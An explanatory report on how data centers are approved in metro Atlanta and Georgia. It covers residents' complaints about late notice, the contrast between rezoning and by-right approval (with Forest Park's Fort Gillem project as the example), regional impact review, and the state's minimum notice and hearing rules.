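# Public input in data center approvals in metro Atlanta

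## What did residents in South Fulton object to in November 2026?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. The servers store files, run websites and online services and, increasingly, do the computing for artificial intelligence. The Atlanta area has become one of the world's largest data center markets. In Georgia, mostly city councils and county boards of commissioners, not the state, decide where data centers can go. They do this through zoning, the local rules on how owners may use their land. State law requires them to notify the public and hold a hearing before they change those rules for a property. Residents of several counties around Atlanta say this process has failed them and that officials approve data centers before people living nearby know about them.

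On Saturday, November 21, 2026, some of those residents met in South Fulton to say so. South Fulton is a city of its own inside Fulton County, southwest of Atlanta. (Local broadcasters sometimes refer to "South Fulton County," which does not exist.)

### The meeting of November 21

*‘It’s just out of control’* (2026), by Susan Hendricks of Atlanta's WSB-TV, is the main account of the residents' objections. They wanted more transparency from their elected officials and a greater say over the data centers going up in several counties. Hendricks reports that they worried deals and rezonings go through before many residents know what is happening. One told her that "we didn't know it was coming until it was too late." Georgia requires signs on the land and notices in a local newspaper, but the people she interviewed thought this was not enough. Their complaint is about the legal standard itself,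 so it could be fair even where officials had met every requirement.

The residents were grateful for a promise by the governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, of a one-year moratorium on data centers, meaning a temporary halt.

*South Fulton Residents Demand Voice in Data Center Deals* (2026), published the next day by the local news site The Atlanta Focal, reports a more concrete request. People at the meeting discussed a multi-district data center task force that would coordinate oversight and give residents a formal channel for comment across county lines. According to the article, community organizer Wanda Mosley also asked what relief the state could offer, and one resident described a lawsuit he is fighting against a developer. The article has no byline and in places follows WSB-TV's wording closely, so the task force is best treated as an idea someone raised, not a demand the meeting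 adopted.

The "consensus" WSB-TV described was among the people its reporter spoke to, and those who spend a Saturday discussing data centers are not a representative sample of the city. But residents had made the same complaint before, both in South Fulton and elsewhere. In June 2026 residents of Paulding County, northwest of Atlanta, packed a commission meeting and alleged a lack of community input, according to WSB-TV's *Paulding County residents pack commission meeting to push back on data center* (2026). In September 2025 dozens of people from South Fulton and neighboring Union City met at a community center to ask how the approval process worked and how they could fight it. Mosley told Capital B Atlanta, a local news outlet, that Union City was very late in sending out information, and that by the time residents learned of a data center it was "often a done deal."

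However, South Fulton's leaders set out the opportunities and risks of the coming projects at a packed town hall, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *South Fulton debates economic gains, environmental costs of new data centers*. By the end of 2025, anyone following local news could have known that data centers were coming to the area. The objection must therefore be narrower, since a person can know about the boom without knowing that a particular site nearby is up for a vote on a particular day.

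### How large the boom is, and why developers come

The same FOX 5 report put the number of data centers planned across southern Fulton County at 20 or more, six of them in the City of South Fulton. A proposal may never reach construction, and much depends on local approvals, power commitments and the market, according to *Data Center Trends in Metro Atlanta and Considerations for Local Communities*, a presentation by the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District. Others are already being built. Hansen (2026) reports in *Georgia data centers fill up as soon as they’re built* that the developer EdgeConneX is building a data center for Microsoft on 136 acres in Union City at a cost of nearly $2 billion.

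Metro Atlanta's data center market has grown very fast. *Data centers in Georgia*, from the city's daily newspaper, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC), cites figures from the real estate firm CBRE that ranked Atlanta sixth among data center markets in 2022. By 2025 only one market in the world was larger. In the first half of 2026 the Atlanta area had more data center space under construction than anywhere else in the United States, passing Northern Virginia for the first time. *Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (Hansen, 2026) gives CBRE's total for space under construction as nearly 2.9 gigawatts.

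CBRE measures space by the electricity the buildings should consume. It mainly tracks centers that lease room to other companies and typically leaves out those that technology companies build for themselves, so the true amount of construction is larger. The water district estimates that one megawatt can supply about 650 homes. At that rate, 2.9 gigawatts would supply nearly 1.9 million homes.

Developers come to metro Atlanta because customers are waiting for data center space. At the end of June 2026, only 1.6 percent of Atlanta's data center space was vacant, against roughly 9 percent for the region's industrial buildings and 25 percent for its offices, and companies had already committed to about 80 percent of the new capacity. A CBRE executive told Hansen that the only limit on construction was the supply of power. According to *Where they stand* (Bunch, 2026), Georgia also offers cheap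 land, access to electricity and state tax breaks, which a state report valued at $2.5 billion in lost revenue for 2026.

Revenue is the main reason for local governments to approve data centers. South Fulton told residents that a single proposed data center could generate $7 million to $10 million for parks, public services and community programs. City council member Linda Pritchett told Capital B Atlanta that revenue was the biggest benefit, but she saw no need to rush and said some of her colleagues wanted a moratorium. The council had already approved an ordinance in June 2025 with criteria for noise and distance from homes, and a new data center project two months later.

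Permanent jobs are a weaker argument for data centers. The Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District estimates that a typical data center has between 5 and 30 jobs, while a headquarters or factory of similar size would have 200 to 1,000. The argument is stronger for construction jobs, since the head of one building company told Hansen that a site in Lithia Springs, west of Atlanta, had about 1,200 tradespeople on it each day.

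### What neighbors fear

Electricity bills come up at almost every meeting. Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, projected in 2025 that it would need another 8,200 megawatts over six years, largely because of industrial growth that includes data centers. Somebody has to pay for the power plants and lines needed to supply that electricity. Chris Manganiello, water policy director at the conservation group Chattahoochee Riverkeeper, told Capital B Atlanta that he expected households to face higher power bills and possibly higher water bills.

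A data center's water use depends heavily on its cooling system. Evaporative systems remove heat by turning water into vapor, and can lose up to 80 percent of that water to the air. Closed-loop systems recirculate a mixture of water and glycol, which costs more to install and run but needs far less water. In metro Atlanta, developers planning evaporative systems have requested as much as 9 million gallons a day, while closed-loop requests typically fall between 5,000 and 50,000, according to the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District. One speculative project cut its request from 9 million gallons to 390,000 by changing its cooling method. The district believes most proposals no longer seek the volumes people first feared, though nothing rules out a design that uses more water.

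So the fear about water is partly out of date as a forecast for the average project, but a case in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, helps explain why it persists. A data center there used nearly 30 million gallons without paying for it, in part because the local utility did not know about one of its hookups, according to *Warnock Calls for Community Protections from Data Centers*, from Senator Warnock's office. A resident who has heard that story will want to know before the vote which cooling system a developer has chosen, and will not accept a general trend as an answer.

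Residents also objected to noise from backup generators, cooling equipment and the constant electrical hum, and to the loss of land and trees, stormwater runoff, construction traffic and lower property values. Some objectors live far from the sites. Yvonne Cole Boone, a South Fulton homeowner, lives about six miles from a proposed data center of 1.9 million square feet. She told Capital B Atlanta that she worried about noise, water, electricity and the tree canopy. She probably wouldn't hear the building from her home, but water supply, power costs and tree cover affect the whole city, and a sign at the edge of the site is a poor way to reach residents who live that far away.

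Southern Fulton's history adds to the distrust. Its mostly Black cities have long taken warehouses and heavy industry, and residents there say the cities in the far north of the county have the power to turn such projects away. But at another local meeting, some South Fulton residents welcomed the economic benefits of data centers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *South Fulton residents debate impact of data centers on their community*.

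### How many Georgians share the objection

For a statewide AJC poll, the University of Georgia's School of Public and International Affairs interviewed 1,000 likely general election voters by telephone between October 7 and 15, 2026. The margin of error was 3.1 percentage points. The poll counted people as likely voters if they said they were registered and would definitely or probably vote, and if they had voted in the 2022 general election, the 2024 general election or the 2026 primary (Sabetai and Minshew, 2026, *Georgia voters share thoughts on race for governor, US Senate and issues*).

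*AJC poll* (Donastorg, 2026) paraphrases the survey question as being about building more data centers in Georgia to serve AI. Sixty-one percent of voters opposed this, including 79 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans. Opponents' top concerns were environmental impact, the quality of life of people living nearby, and water and electricity use.

Those numbers are close to the national result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* also found that 61 percent of US adults opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since a survey in February and March. The match is partly coincidental, since the AJC poll asked about the whole state. By the November midterm elections, the industry was a political liability, and Hansen (2026), in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*,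 wrote that AI and data centers had both had a rough few weeks.

The poll is good evidence that many Georgians do not want more data centers, but it does not measure whether residents were given notice of them. A voter among the 61 percent might have received a letter and spoken at the hearing, while a voter who favors data centers might resent learning about one only when construction began. There was some agreement between the parties on local consent. Bunch reported that Rick Jackson, the Republican whom Bottoms defeated, had made local support the first of his five conditions for a project. Residents in South Fulton objected largely to how officials decide, and judging that complaint takes some knowledge of zoning.

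### What it means to rezone land

A zoning ordinance divides a city or county into districts, such as agricultural, residential or light industrial, and lists the uses each district allows. If a district allows a use by right, staff issue the permits without a vote by elected officials. Other uses require a special use permit, which officials grant or refuse case by case, often with conditions. If the district doesn't allow a use at all, the landowner has to ask for a rezoning, which moves the land into a different district.

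To put a data center on a farm in an agricultural district that does not allow one, a developer applies to have the land rezoned as industrial. If the elected council or commission approves, the new zoning stays with the land, and a later owner can generally use it for anything the industrial district permits. This is why residents put so much weight on the rezoning vote. It decides whether the land can be used for industry, which matters most to the neighbors, and it often comes early, when the design is still loose and the eventual occupant may be unknown. Many data center proposals in metro Atlanta involve a request to rezone farmland or light-industrial land, according to the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District.

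Officials can also change the wording of the ordinance, which planners call a text amendment. In DeKalb County, east of Atlanta, residents nearly missed a proposed amendment that would have defined data centers and allowed them in more areas. The proposal didn't name a site, so no particular neighbors had reason to be alarmed. Gina Mangham, an attorney who organizes against data centers there, told Capital B Atlanta that people watch for actual developments and pay little attention to text amendments.

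City councils vote on rezonings inside city limits, and county commissions vote on those on unincorporated land, which belongs to no city. Fulton County's commissioners therefore do not vote on a rezoning in the City of South Fulton, and South Fulton's council does not vote on one in Union City. Residents near a city line can find that the officials they elect have no power over a site across the road. A task force that crossed district and county lines would at least address that problem, whatever powers it had.

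### Four claims inside one complaint

South Fulton residents and other critics in the region have made four main claims: notice came too late, officials or developers withheld information, public comments had no effect, and some projects didn't require a hearing. The complaint "We didn't know until it was too late" could refer to more than one of these. The claims call for different evidence, and any one could be true while the others were false.

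The South Fulton residents' most direct complaint was that notice came too late. Testing that claim means comparing the date a sign went up or a newspaper notice ran with the date of the vote, then asking whether anyone saw the notice and whether a working person had time to learn of the project and prepare for the hearing. Matt Garbett, who chairs the land-use committee of a neighborhood association in Atlanta, told Capital B Atlanta that residents do have some time to catch a proposal because it goes through several committees and readings. But he said the system relies on private citizens with the free time to read through dull lists of legislation.

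Withholding information is a more serious charge because it implies a choice. The call for transparency and the talk of deals both suggest it. A notice can go out on time but give neighbors only a parcel number and a proposed district, leaving out the company, the power demand and the cooling system. The resident WSB-TV quoted said people had not known that the project was coming or what it was. Proof that officials had such details and kept them back would support the charge, but officials could not have disclosed details that a developer had not yet settled.

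Mosley's phrase about a done deal implies that the outcome is settled before the hearing and that public comments make no difference. This is hard to prove from a single vote, because officials may listen carefully to a hundred opponents and still conclude that the tax revenue or the landowner's rights should prevail. Testing the claim would require looking across many cases for applications that officials rejected, delayed or changed after the public objected.

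The claim that some projects need no hearing relates more to a longer argument in southern Fulton about old zoning than to the November meeting. Mosley told Capital B Atlanta that local governments use the excuse that they cannot refuse a development that complies with existing zoning. She answered that these projects start as rezoning requests, which a city can refuse. But she also blamed decisions from decades ago, when Fulton County still governed the area and put industrial districts too close to homes. These two points apply to different sites. A developer who buys farmland will usually need a rezoning and a public hearing, but may need neither on land the county had already zoned industrial, if the district allows data centers by right.

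## Who approves a data center, and when is no public hearing needed?

Who approves a data center depends on the site's zoning. If the zoning allows data centers by right, planning staff decide every local permit and no public hearing is needed. A rezoning or special use permit requires a public hearing and a vote.

### From land purchase to construction

Developers often commit to land before they know whether they will get their approvals. In *Freeze, Study, Regulate, Repeat*, the law firm Thompson Hine advises them to write purchase contracts that let them withdraw if approvals fail or a moratorium blocks the project. A land deal therefore doesn't prove that officials have agreed to anything.

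On the by-right path, the developer submits site plans and engineering drawings, and staff check them against the written rules on matters such as height, drainage and distance from the property line. Staff have no general power to refuse a permit because they think the project is a bad idea. If the plans comply, staff issue a land disturbance permit, which lets the developer clear and grade the site, and then a building permit. Once construction ends, a certificate of occupancy allows the building to open. When the City of Milton, in north Fulton County, paused data center applications, it included all of these approvals as well as rezonings and special use permits.

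For a rezoning or special use permit, planning staff first write a report recommending approval, denial or approval with conditions. The planning commission, an appointed board, then reviews the application and makes its own recommendation. The elected city council or county commission makes the final decision and can go against both recommendations.

Digital Realty, a large data center company, needs the Atlanta city council to amend a ban before it can build a data center in the West End area. In September 2024 the council banned data centers around the Beltline, a loop of trails circling the inner city, and within half a mile of any MARTA transit station. Digital Realty proposed its project just afterwards. City staff recommended the amendment, but the neighborhood planning unit and the city's Zoning Review Board recommended against it, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's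 *Atlantans organize ahead of Zoning Committee vote on West End data center* (2026). In July 2026 Digital Realty put off the council vote to allow more discussion. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the project cannot proceed without that vote.

Rezoning can take more than a year. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026) describes 15 months of debate in Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, during which the county imposed a moratorium and rewrote its zoning code. Commissioners then narrowly approved the rezoning. The rezoning is not always the last vote. In November 2026, commissioners in Effingham County, near Savannah, approved the site plan for a $20 billion OpenAI data center, but the developer needed further approvals before construction, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan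 for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026).

### How data centers come to be allowed by right

Officials sometimes choose to let data centers be approved without a public hearing. In January 2026, DeKalb County (2026) considered a draft ordinance that would allow its two smaller classes of data center by right in industrial districts. Larger ones could also avoid a special use permit if they were built on redeveloped industrial sites and met certain conditions. Because the draft was specifically about data centers, people who objected to these rules could at least argue against them.

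Other local governments never made such a choice. Many industrial districts date from before large data centers existed, and they list uses such as manufacturing, storage and distribution. Local zoning practices often don't cover data centers, according to *Data Center Trends in Georgia and Considerations for Local Communities* (Benoît, 2026), a presentation for the Atlanta Regional Commission, the planning agency for the city and 11 surrounding counties. Local governments have only recently begun to write rules for them. In October 2025, the state's public broadcaster counted half a dozen cities and counties that had created data center ordinances since September 2024 (GPB, 2025). By June 2026, 34 counties and 23 cities had drafted rules, according to Thompson Hine.

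When an ordinance does not mention data centers, a planner has to decide whether one of its listed uses covers them. The planner may treat a data center as a kind of warehouse or industrial plant and conclude that the district already allows it, or may read the list strictly and conclude that it does not. Officials in Griffin, south of Atlanta, considered data centers not allowed because their code did not specifically allow them, either by right or with a special use permit, according to WSB-TV. Two cities whose ordinances do not mention data centers can therefore treat the same project differently, and residents may never hear about the interpretation that decided it.

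State planners also had trouble classifying data centers. Rusty Haywood, deputy commissioner of the Georgia Department of Community Affairs, told The Current (2025), a coastal Georgia news site, that some regional commissions had treated data centers as industrial and some as commercial, while others had not processed them at all.

Zoning can also remain in place after the project it was meant for falls through. In Hampton, in Henry County, officials rezoned 900 acres in 2008 for a mixed-use development called Henderson Farms, which the Great Recession stopped. The Henry Reporter's *Data Center Approved to Locate off Georgia 20 in Hampton* reports that a data center has now been approved for 133 of those acres. Hampton still required a special use permit, which it calls a conditional use permit, so officials had to decide on the data center itself. If the 2008 zoning had allowed data centers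 by right, the developer could have sought approval directly from staff.

### Forest Park: a data center without a council vote

Digital Realty plans a data center campus in Forest Park, a Clayton County city roughly 10 miles south of downtown Atlanta. The site covers about 97 acres of Fort Gillem, a former Army base. The company's *Bringing long-term investment to Forest Park* describes two buildings totaling about 1.9 million square feet, with an initial computing load of 212 megawatts. The company puts the investment at about $3 billion, including more than $100 million for environmental work and preparing the ground for construction. It expects the first phase to open in early 2028 and support 60 to 75 permanent jobs.

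A data center project in Forest Park's Fort Gillem district did not need review or approval by the mayor and council because the district had industrial zoning and allowed data centers by right. Planning director Nicole Dozier explained this on June 20, 2025, according to the City of Forest Park's *Urban Design Review Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). City manager Carl Geffken later confirmed that the city's zoning allowed data centers "by right," according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium approved by metro Atlanta City in special meeting*.

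The design review board, which considers how buildings look, held a narrow public hearing at noon on a Friday and finished within an hour. Residents talked about water, electricity, tax reductions and contamination from an old landfill on the site. One man said many people had not known about the project and had missed the chance to speak before the city council. But residents had no chance to speak to the council about the zoning, because it had nothing to vote on.

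The board could do little about most of these objections. Its criteria concern whether a design suits its surroundings, whether its parts fit together, and whether it protects scenery and spares neighbors an ugly view. None deals with power, water or air pollution. The chairman, Rodney Givens, was concerned that the discussion had gone beyond exterior appearance, though he also wanted the developer to communicate better with the community. The board voted unanimously to postpone the item.

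The city then invited residents to a town hall on the evening of July 2, according to the City of Forest Park's *Community Town Hall Meeting* notice. By the time the project returned to the board on July 18, the developer had submitted a new site plan, a revised landscape buffer and more information about noise. The *Urban Design Review Board Staff Report* (Irons-Kumassah, 2025) recommended approval with six conditions, including soundproofed exterior walls, an eight-foot masonry wall on the north and west sides, and a 15-foot planted strip. These conditions would improve the project for the people next door, but none concerned whether to build the data center.

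The land north and west of the site is outside the city limits, so even if the decision had gone to a council vote, neighbors there would have had a hearing but no say in electing the council.

A much smaller project in the same city did need a council vote. On July 17, 2025, the day before the data center returned to the design board, Forest Park's planning commission approved a request to open a childcare center on West Street, in a single-family district, and the request went on to the council (City of Forest Park, 2025). At the August 4 hearing, nobody spoke for or against it, the motion to approve failed, and the council postponed the decision for two weeks, according to the City of Forest Park's *City Council Regular Session Draft Action Minutes* (2025). The childcare center needed a council vote and the $3 billion data center did not because a zoning ordinance sorts projects mainly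 by whether they suit the district. A childcare center among houses raised a question that an industrial building on industrial land did not. The weakness of this approach is that a district's list of uses may reveal nothing about how much power or water a building will need.

State environmental permitting gave the public another narrow opportunity for input. From February 24 to March 25, 2026, anyone could comment on the developer's request for a variance from state environmental law to build within the protected strip beside streams in the second phase, according to the Georgia Environmental Protection Division's *Public Notice* (2026). By then the project was well advanced. On January 4, 2025, more than five months before residents spoke at the design hearing, the permit holder had bought credits to offset the first phase's damage to streams, according to a separate notice from the division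 (2026).

Forest Park's council later approved a 90-day moratorium on data center applications at a special meeting. WSB-TV reported that the city planned to define data centers, decide where they could go, require buffers between them and homes, and hold companies accountable if they left. These plans largely support what a resident told the design board in 2025, that the zoning code predated massive data centers. But in the same report, the station still gave early 2028 as the expected opening of the Fort Gillem site.

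### Warehouses and Savannah's rule

A data center can be even less visible to neighbors when it goes into an existing building. If a company buys a warehouse in a district that allows data centers by right, it doesn't have to clear land or post a rezoning sign, and it may need only building and occupancy permits.

Savannah, on the coast and well outside metro Atlanta, has made the clearest attempt to deal with this. The city has several million square feet of vacant warehouse space, and smaller operators have looked into turning empty buildings into data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). On August 27, 2026, the city council unanimously adopted a 155-day moratorium, The Current (2026) reported. The moratorium covers new data centers of 10 megawatts or more and the conversion of warehouses and other industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet.

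According to the ordinance text that the City of Savannah prepared for the vote, converting a warehouse into a data center changes its use in a way that officials did not contemplate when they approved the original zoning, and the city had no standards for the cooling equipment, generators or electrical load involved. During the moratorium, city employees may not accept or process applications for a conversion, including those for building permits and changes of occupancy, which staff would normally approve for a by-right project. The rule applies whether a warehouse is empty or in use, so that an owner cannot avoid it by pointing to a tenant.

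The text is not entirely clear, however, because one clause applies the moratorium to these conversions regardless of electrical capacity, while another exempts data centers below 10 megawatts. A five-megawatt data center in a 250,000-square-foot warehouse seems to fall under both clauses.

Metro Atlanta has empty industrial buildings too. One speaker at the Forest Park hearing mentioned a data center already operating in a former JCPenney outlet. In DeKalb County, the property owner Shadowbox (2026) applied to planning staff to change the use covered by a land disturbance permit. In June 2026, staff refused to review the application because of the county's moratorium on data centers. Shadowbox appealed, arguing that it had acquired the right to build before the moratorium began in July 2025.

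### What the regional review adds

A large project on either path also has to go through a Development of Regional Impact (DRI) review, which is meant to inform neighboring governments and state agencies about projects that could affect them. The state's Department of Community Affairs writes the rules, and in metro Atlanta the Atlanta Regional Commission runs the reviews.

Data centers had no category of their own until recently. The department had last revised its standards in 2014, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), and in June 2025 it stopped accepting new data centers for review while it decided how to treat them. Cities and counties kept approving projects during the pause. Forest Park's design board held its hearing that June. On November 20, 2025, the department's board adopted new rules that, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), should make it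 easier for the public to find out where developers have proposed data centers.

The Georgia Department of Community Affairs' *Developments of Regional Impact* (2025) contains the rules in force for metro Atlanta since December 15, 2025. In most of the region, a data center qualifies as a development of regional impact if it has more than 300,000 square feet of floor space or covers more than 200 acres. In rural areas, the floor-space threshold is 500,000 square feet. The Forest Park campus, at about 1.9 million square feet, would be about six times the lower threshold.

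The local government, not the developer, starts the process. When it receives a request for action on a project that may be large enough to qualify, it must contact the regional commission. The commission arranges a meeting within 10 days, then has five days to decide whether the project qualifies. The developer supplies the details, which the commission sends to the "affected parties." They have 15 days to comment, and the commission completes its report within five days after the comment period. Extensions can add up to 90 days.

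The report must include the comments received, the likely effects on neighboring jurisdictions, and how the project fits the regional plan. The commission may do a wider assessment of local benefits and harms only if the host government asks. The Georgia Regional Transportation Authority runs its own review at the same time.

The definition of affected parties covers local governments, public agencies and regional commissions, but not residents. A resident can look up a project on the state's DRI website and ask a neighboring city to comment, but the rules do not give individuals a comment period or a hearing. Local governments may hold community meetings during the review, but the rules do not require them to.

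The report also isn't binding. Its contents are "purely advisory" under the department's rules, and the host government can approve a project that the commission has criticized. Chauveau (2025) made the same point about the findings in slides for a state planning conference.

The review still matters for by-right projects because a request for a building permit, a land disturbance permit or a sewer connection can trigger it, as a rezoning can. The local government cannot issue permits until the review ends, so a large data center that needs no hearing should still have a public record before construction. This may be the most useful part of the new rules for residents worried about learning of a project too late.

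The thresholds are based on floor space and acreage, not electricity or water use, so a compact building with a heavy power demand can avoid review. When the department proposed the new category, environmental advocates and community activists asked it to lower the size threshold, according to Capitol Beat, a state politics news service. The rules do cover redevelopment, and they require the commission to consider how much a new use would change the demand on utilities. Converting a 400,000-square-foot suburban warehouse into a data center would therefore need review, but converting a 250,000-square-foot one would not, unless the site covered more than 200 acres.

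Enforcement is also weak. The first time a local government skips the review, it must attend a meeting where regional staff explain the process. If it skips the review again within two years, the state board may suspend its status as a "qualified local government" for up to a year. Some state funding depends on that status. The rules do not provide for canceling the project's permits.

### Arguments for and against by-right approval

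The main argument for by-right approval is predictability. Someone who buys industrial land pays partly for what the zoning allows, and has good reason to object if officials change their minds after the purchase. Delay also costs money. Thompson Hine's advice to developers is largely about tracking moratoriums and new ordinances whose timing they cannot control. A developer who watched Coweta County take 15 months would understandably prefer land that needs no vote.

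By-right approval also treats owners equally. Two companies with the same plans in the same district should get the same answer, even if one has friends on the council or draws a crowd of opponents. Because Georgia law guards against arbitrary decisions, Savannah's ordinance included written criteria for exceptions so that no official would have "uncontrolled discretion." A hearing gives residents influence, but it can also favor whoever has the most time or the best lawyer.

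Defenders of by-right approval can also argue that the public had a say when officials adopted the zoning. That argument is good where a council has recently debated data centers and decided where to allow them, but much weaker where the district was zoned decades ago with warehouses in mind. People who accepted an industrial district then had no reason to consider a building that draws 212 megawatts, and many of today's residents did not live there at the time.

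Opponents also object that by-right approval leaves nobody accountable, because the council does not vote and the ordinance leaves planners no choice. Staff cannot negotiate over a project's water use or ask for a contribution to a local park unless the ordinance gives them grounds to. In a rezoning, elected officials can attach conditions and have to take a position in public.

A city can allow data centers by right and still limit their noise, require closed-loop cooling or set a minimum distance from homes, provided it writes those standards before anyone applies. It can also allow small data centers by right and require a vote on large ones. Vimalanathan (2026), in *McIntosh County mandates special use permits for potential data centers*, reports that the coastal county went further in November 2026 by requiring a special use permit, and therefore a public hearing, for data centers. By-right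 approval is easiest to defend where officials knew they were allowing data centers. Forest Park wrote its definitions only after the Fort Gillem project, which suggests that its officials had not thought the matter through.

### How many projects have gone through by right?

There appears to be no public count of Georgia data centers approved by right. Georgia Tech's online hub, described in *EPIcenter Launches Georgia Data Center Ordinance Hub*, tracks local rules but not how each project was approved. According to WSB Radio, a University of Georgia report found more than 60 data centers operating in the state, 35 under construction and plans for nearly 250 more. These figures are not broken down by type of approval. Thompson Hine cites lower totals from industry reports, with about 17 in operation and more than 80 planned.

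Indirect evidence suggests that many of the largest projects need a vote. Benoît notes that most proposals seek large tracts of land, and many in metro Atlanta come with a rezoning request. By-right approval is more likely on older industrial sites and in existing buildings, where projects attract less attention and are hardest to count from news reports. Finding the actual share of projects that need a vote would require checking each city's and county's permit files.

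## What notice and hearing does Georgia law guarantee?

Before a city or county rezones land or grants a special use permit, Georgia law guarantees one public hearing, newspaper notice at least 15 days beforehand, and at least ten minutes for each side to speak. If a landowner or developer requested the rezoning, a sign must also go up on the property. State law gives neighbors no right to a mailed notice, an evening hearing, or any gap between the hearing and the vote.

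These rules are in the Zoning Procedures Law, which sets a minimum for every city and county that uses zoning. Most of the present text comes from the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1405* (2022), and legislators have amended it twice since. *House Bill 1073* (2024) removed an extra hearing for drug treatment facilities, and *House Bill 155* (2025) changed several details, effective July 1, 2025. The rules seem not to have changed in 2026, since the *Preliminary Final Legislative Report* (2026) from ACCG, the association of Georgia's county commissioners, lists no bill on zoning notices or hearings among those that passed.

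### Which decisions need a hearing

A local government must hold a hearing before it makes a "zoning decision." The term covers adopting or repealing a zoning ordinance, changing its wording, zoning land that a city is annexing, and granting or denying a rezoning or special use permit. It also covers conditions and variances that officials decide along with a rezoning or special use permit. (A variance excuses an owner from a rule such as a height limit.)

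Since July 2025, the definition has included later changes to those conditions. If a council approves a data center on the condition that it use closed-loop cooling, and the developer asks a year later to drop that condition, the council must now give notice and hold another hearing. The 2022 wording mentioned only conditions decided along with the original approval, so a city might have argued that it could make the change without another hearing.

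A zoning decision must also be a final legislative action. A permit that planning staff issue by right doesn't qualify, which is why Forest Park's council never held a hearing on the Fort Gillem project. The Supreme Court of Georgia (2001) held that a reasonable temporary moratorium doesn't need a hearing under this law either.

Officials cannot avoid the hearing by privately promising a developer a zoning change, though they may well make up their minds before it is held. In *Buckner v. Douglas County* (2005), the Georgia Court of Appeals considered a letter from the county commission to a developer. According to the case notes in Syfert Injury Law Firm's *2018 Georgia Code 36-66-4* (2018), the notice and hearing rules applied because the letter amounted to an agreement to amend the zoning ordinance.

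The Zoning Procedures Law does not apply to all rules about land. The same notes describe a 2003 federal case in which the city of Warner Robins had restricted where adult businesses could open and how large their lots had to be. The court decided that the restrictions were not a zoning ordinance because they regulated one type of activity, not the general use of land. A city with a separate ordinance on data center noise might make the same argument. If it succeeded, residents would have no right under the law to a hearing on that ordinance.

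### What the notice has to include

The local government must publish a notice in a newspaper of general circulation between 15 and 45 days before the hearing. Every notice must give the time, place and purpose of the hearing. If a landowner or developer requested the rezoning, the notice must also give the property's location, present zoning and proposed zoning.

A notice could meet that standard without containing the words "data center." It could give the location of a 200-acre tract and the owner's proposed zoning change from agricultural to light industrial. The state rules don't require the company's name, the size of the buildings, or the amount of electricity and water they would use, so a notice that omits these details is still lawful.

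The sign must go up in a conspicuous place on the property, also between 15 and 45 days before the hearing. State law leaves its wording to the local ordinance, so depending on the city, a sign might describe the project or give little more than a case number.

The 45-day limit on signs is new. Until July 2025, the law required a sign at least 15 days before the hearing and set no maximum, so a city could put one up two months early. Read literally, the current text no longer allows that. The change matches the sign rule to the newspaper rule, but it doesn't help residents who say they learn of projects too late. It also seems to have attracted little attention. The Georgia Municipal Association supported the bill, but its summary, *HB 155* (2025), covers annexation disputes and appeals, not signs. A city can still warn people earlier by letter or at a community meeting, because the limit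 applies only to the sign and newspaper notice that state law requires.

Georgia's courts have enforced the notice period to the day. In *C & H Development, LLC v. Franklin County* (2008), a company challenged a permit for its neighbor to build four chicken houses. The Georgia Court of Appeals held the permit invalid because the county had published its notice 46 days before the hearing, according to the attorneys' guide *Zoning Land Mines*. *Zoning and Land Use Law*, by Webb, Ernst and colleagues, notes that the court did not extend the 45-day limit even though the 45th day fell on a weekend.

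One extra day of notice seems unlikely to have harmed anyone. Strict enforcement lets neighbors challenge an approval when officials skip required steps, but it also means that a landowner who has done everything correctly can lose a permit because a clerk miscounted the days.

### Decisions without a sign, and neighbors without a letter

The sign requirement applies only when someone other than the local government asks for a rezoning. A rezoning that a city starts itself, as South Fulton has done, needs no sign under state law. A special use permit doesn't need one either, no matter who applies, even though it is often the decision in which officials consider a particular data center on a particular site. If a developer applies for a rezoning and a special use permit together, one hearing can cover both, but the rezoning still requires a sign.

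Text amendments don't need a sign either. In *Atlanta Bio-Med v. DeKalb County* (1991), the Georgia Supreme Court held that an amendment of general application is not a rezoning for purposes of the sign requirement, according to the Syfert Injury Law Firm notes. A practical reason is that an amendment allowing data centers in every industrial district has no single site where a sign would go. That reason doesn't apply to a special use permit or a city's plan to rezone one tract.

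State law does not require anyone to write to the neighbors. The only letter it provides for goes to the owner of the property in question, who will usually know about the request already, when an appointed board is about to hear a request such as a separate variance.

The table sets out the state minimum for the decisions most relevant to data centers, with changes to single-family zoning for comparison.

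| Decision | Newspaper notice | Sign on the land | Public hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning requested by an owner or developer | 15 to 45 days ahead | 15 to 45 days ahead | One |
| Rezoning started by the local government | 15 to 45 days ahead | None | One |
| Special use permit | 15 to 45 days ahead | None | One |
| Text amendment allowing data centers in a district | 15 to 45 days ahead | None | One |
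| Building permit for a by-right project | None | None | None |
| Text amendment opening single-family zones to apartments | 15 to 45 days before each hearing, in a large notice | Yes | Three, at least one in the evening |

### The shortest lawful calendar

Suppose a developer asks a city to rezone a farm. On Tuesday, March 2, 2027, the city publishes its newspaper notice and a sign goes up by the road. The hearing can take place 15 days later, on Wednesday, March 17. The Zoning Procedures Law doesn't prevent the council from voting immediately after the hearing, so the process could go from first notice to final vote in 15 days, including two weekends.

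A resident who first notices the sign on Saturday, March 13, has four days to find the application, work out what the proposed district allows, tell her neighbors and arrange to be free for the Wednesday hearing. She may already have missed the March 12 deadline for disclosing campaign gifts. Opponents of a rezoning who have made gifts totaling $250 in the previous two years must disclose them five days before the hearing, according to *Key Issues In Making Zoning & Land Use Decisions*, an older guide by Georgia attorneys.

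Few large data center applications move this quickly. Review by the planning commission and the regional commission gives attentive residents more time to learn of a proposal, but it doesn't lengthen the notice period. A city could spend six months on an application and still publish its first newspaper notice 15 days before the hearing.

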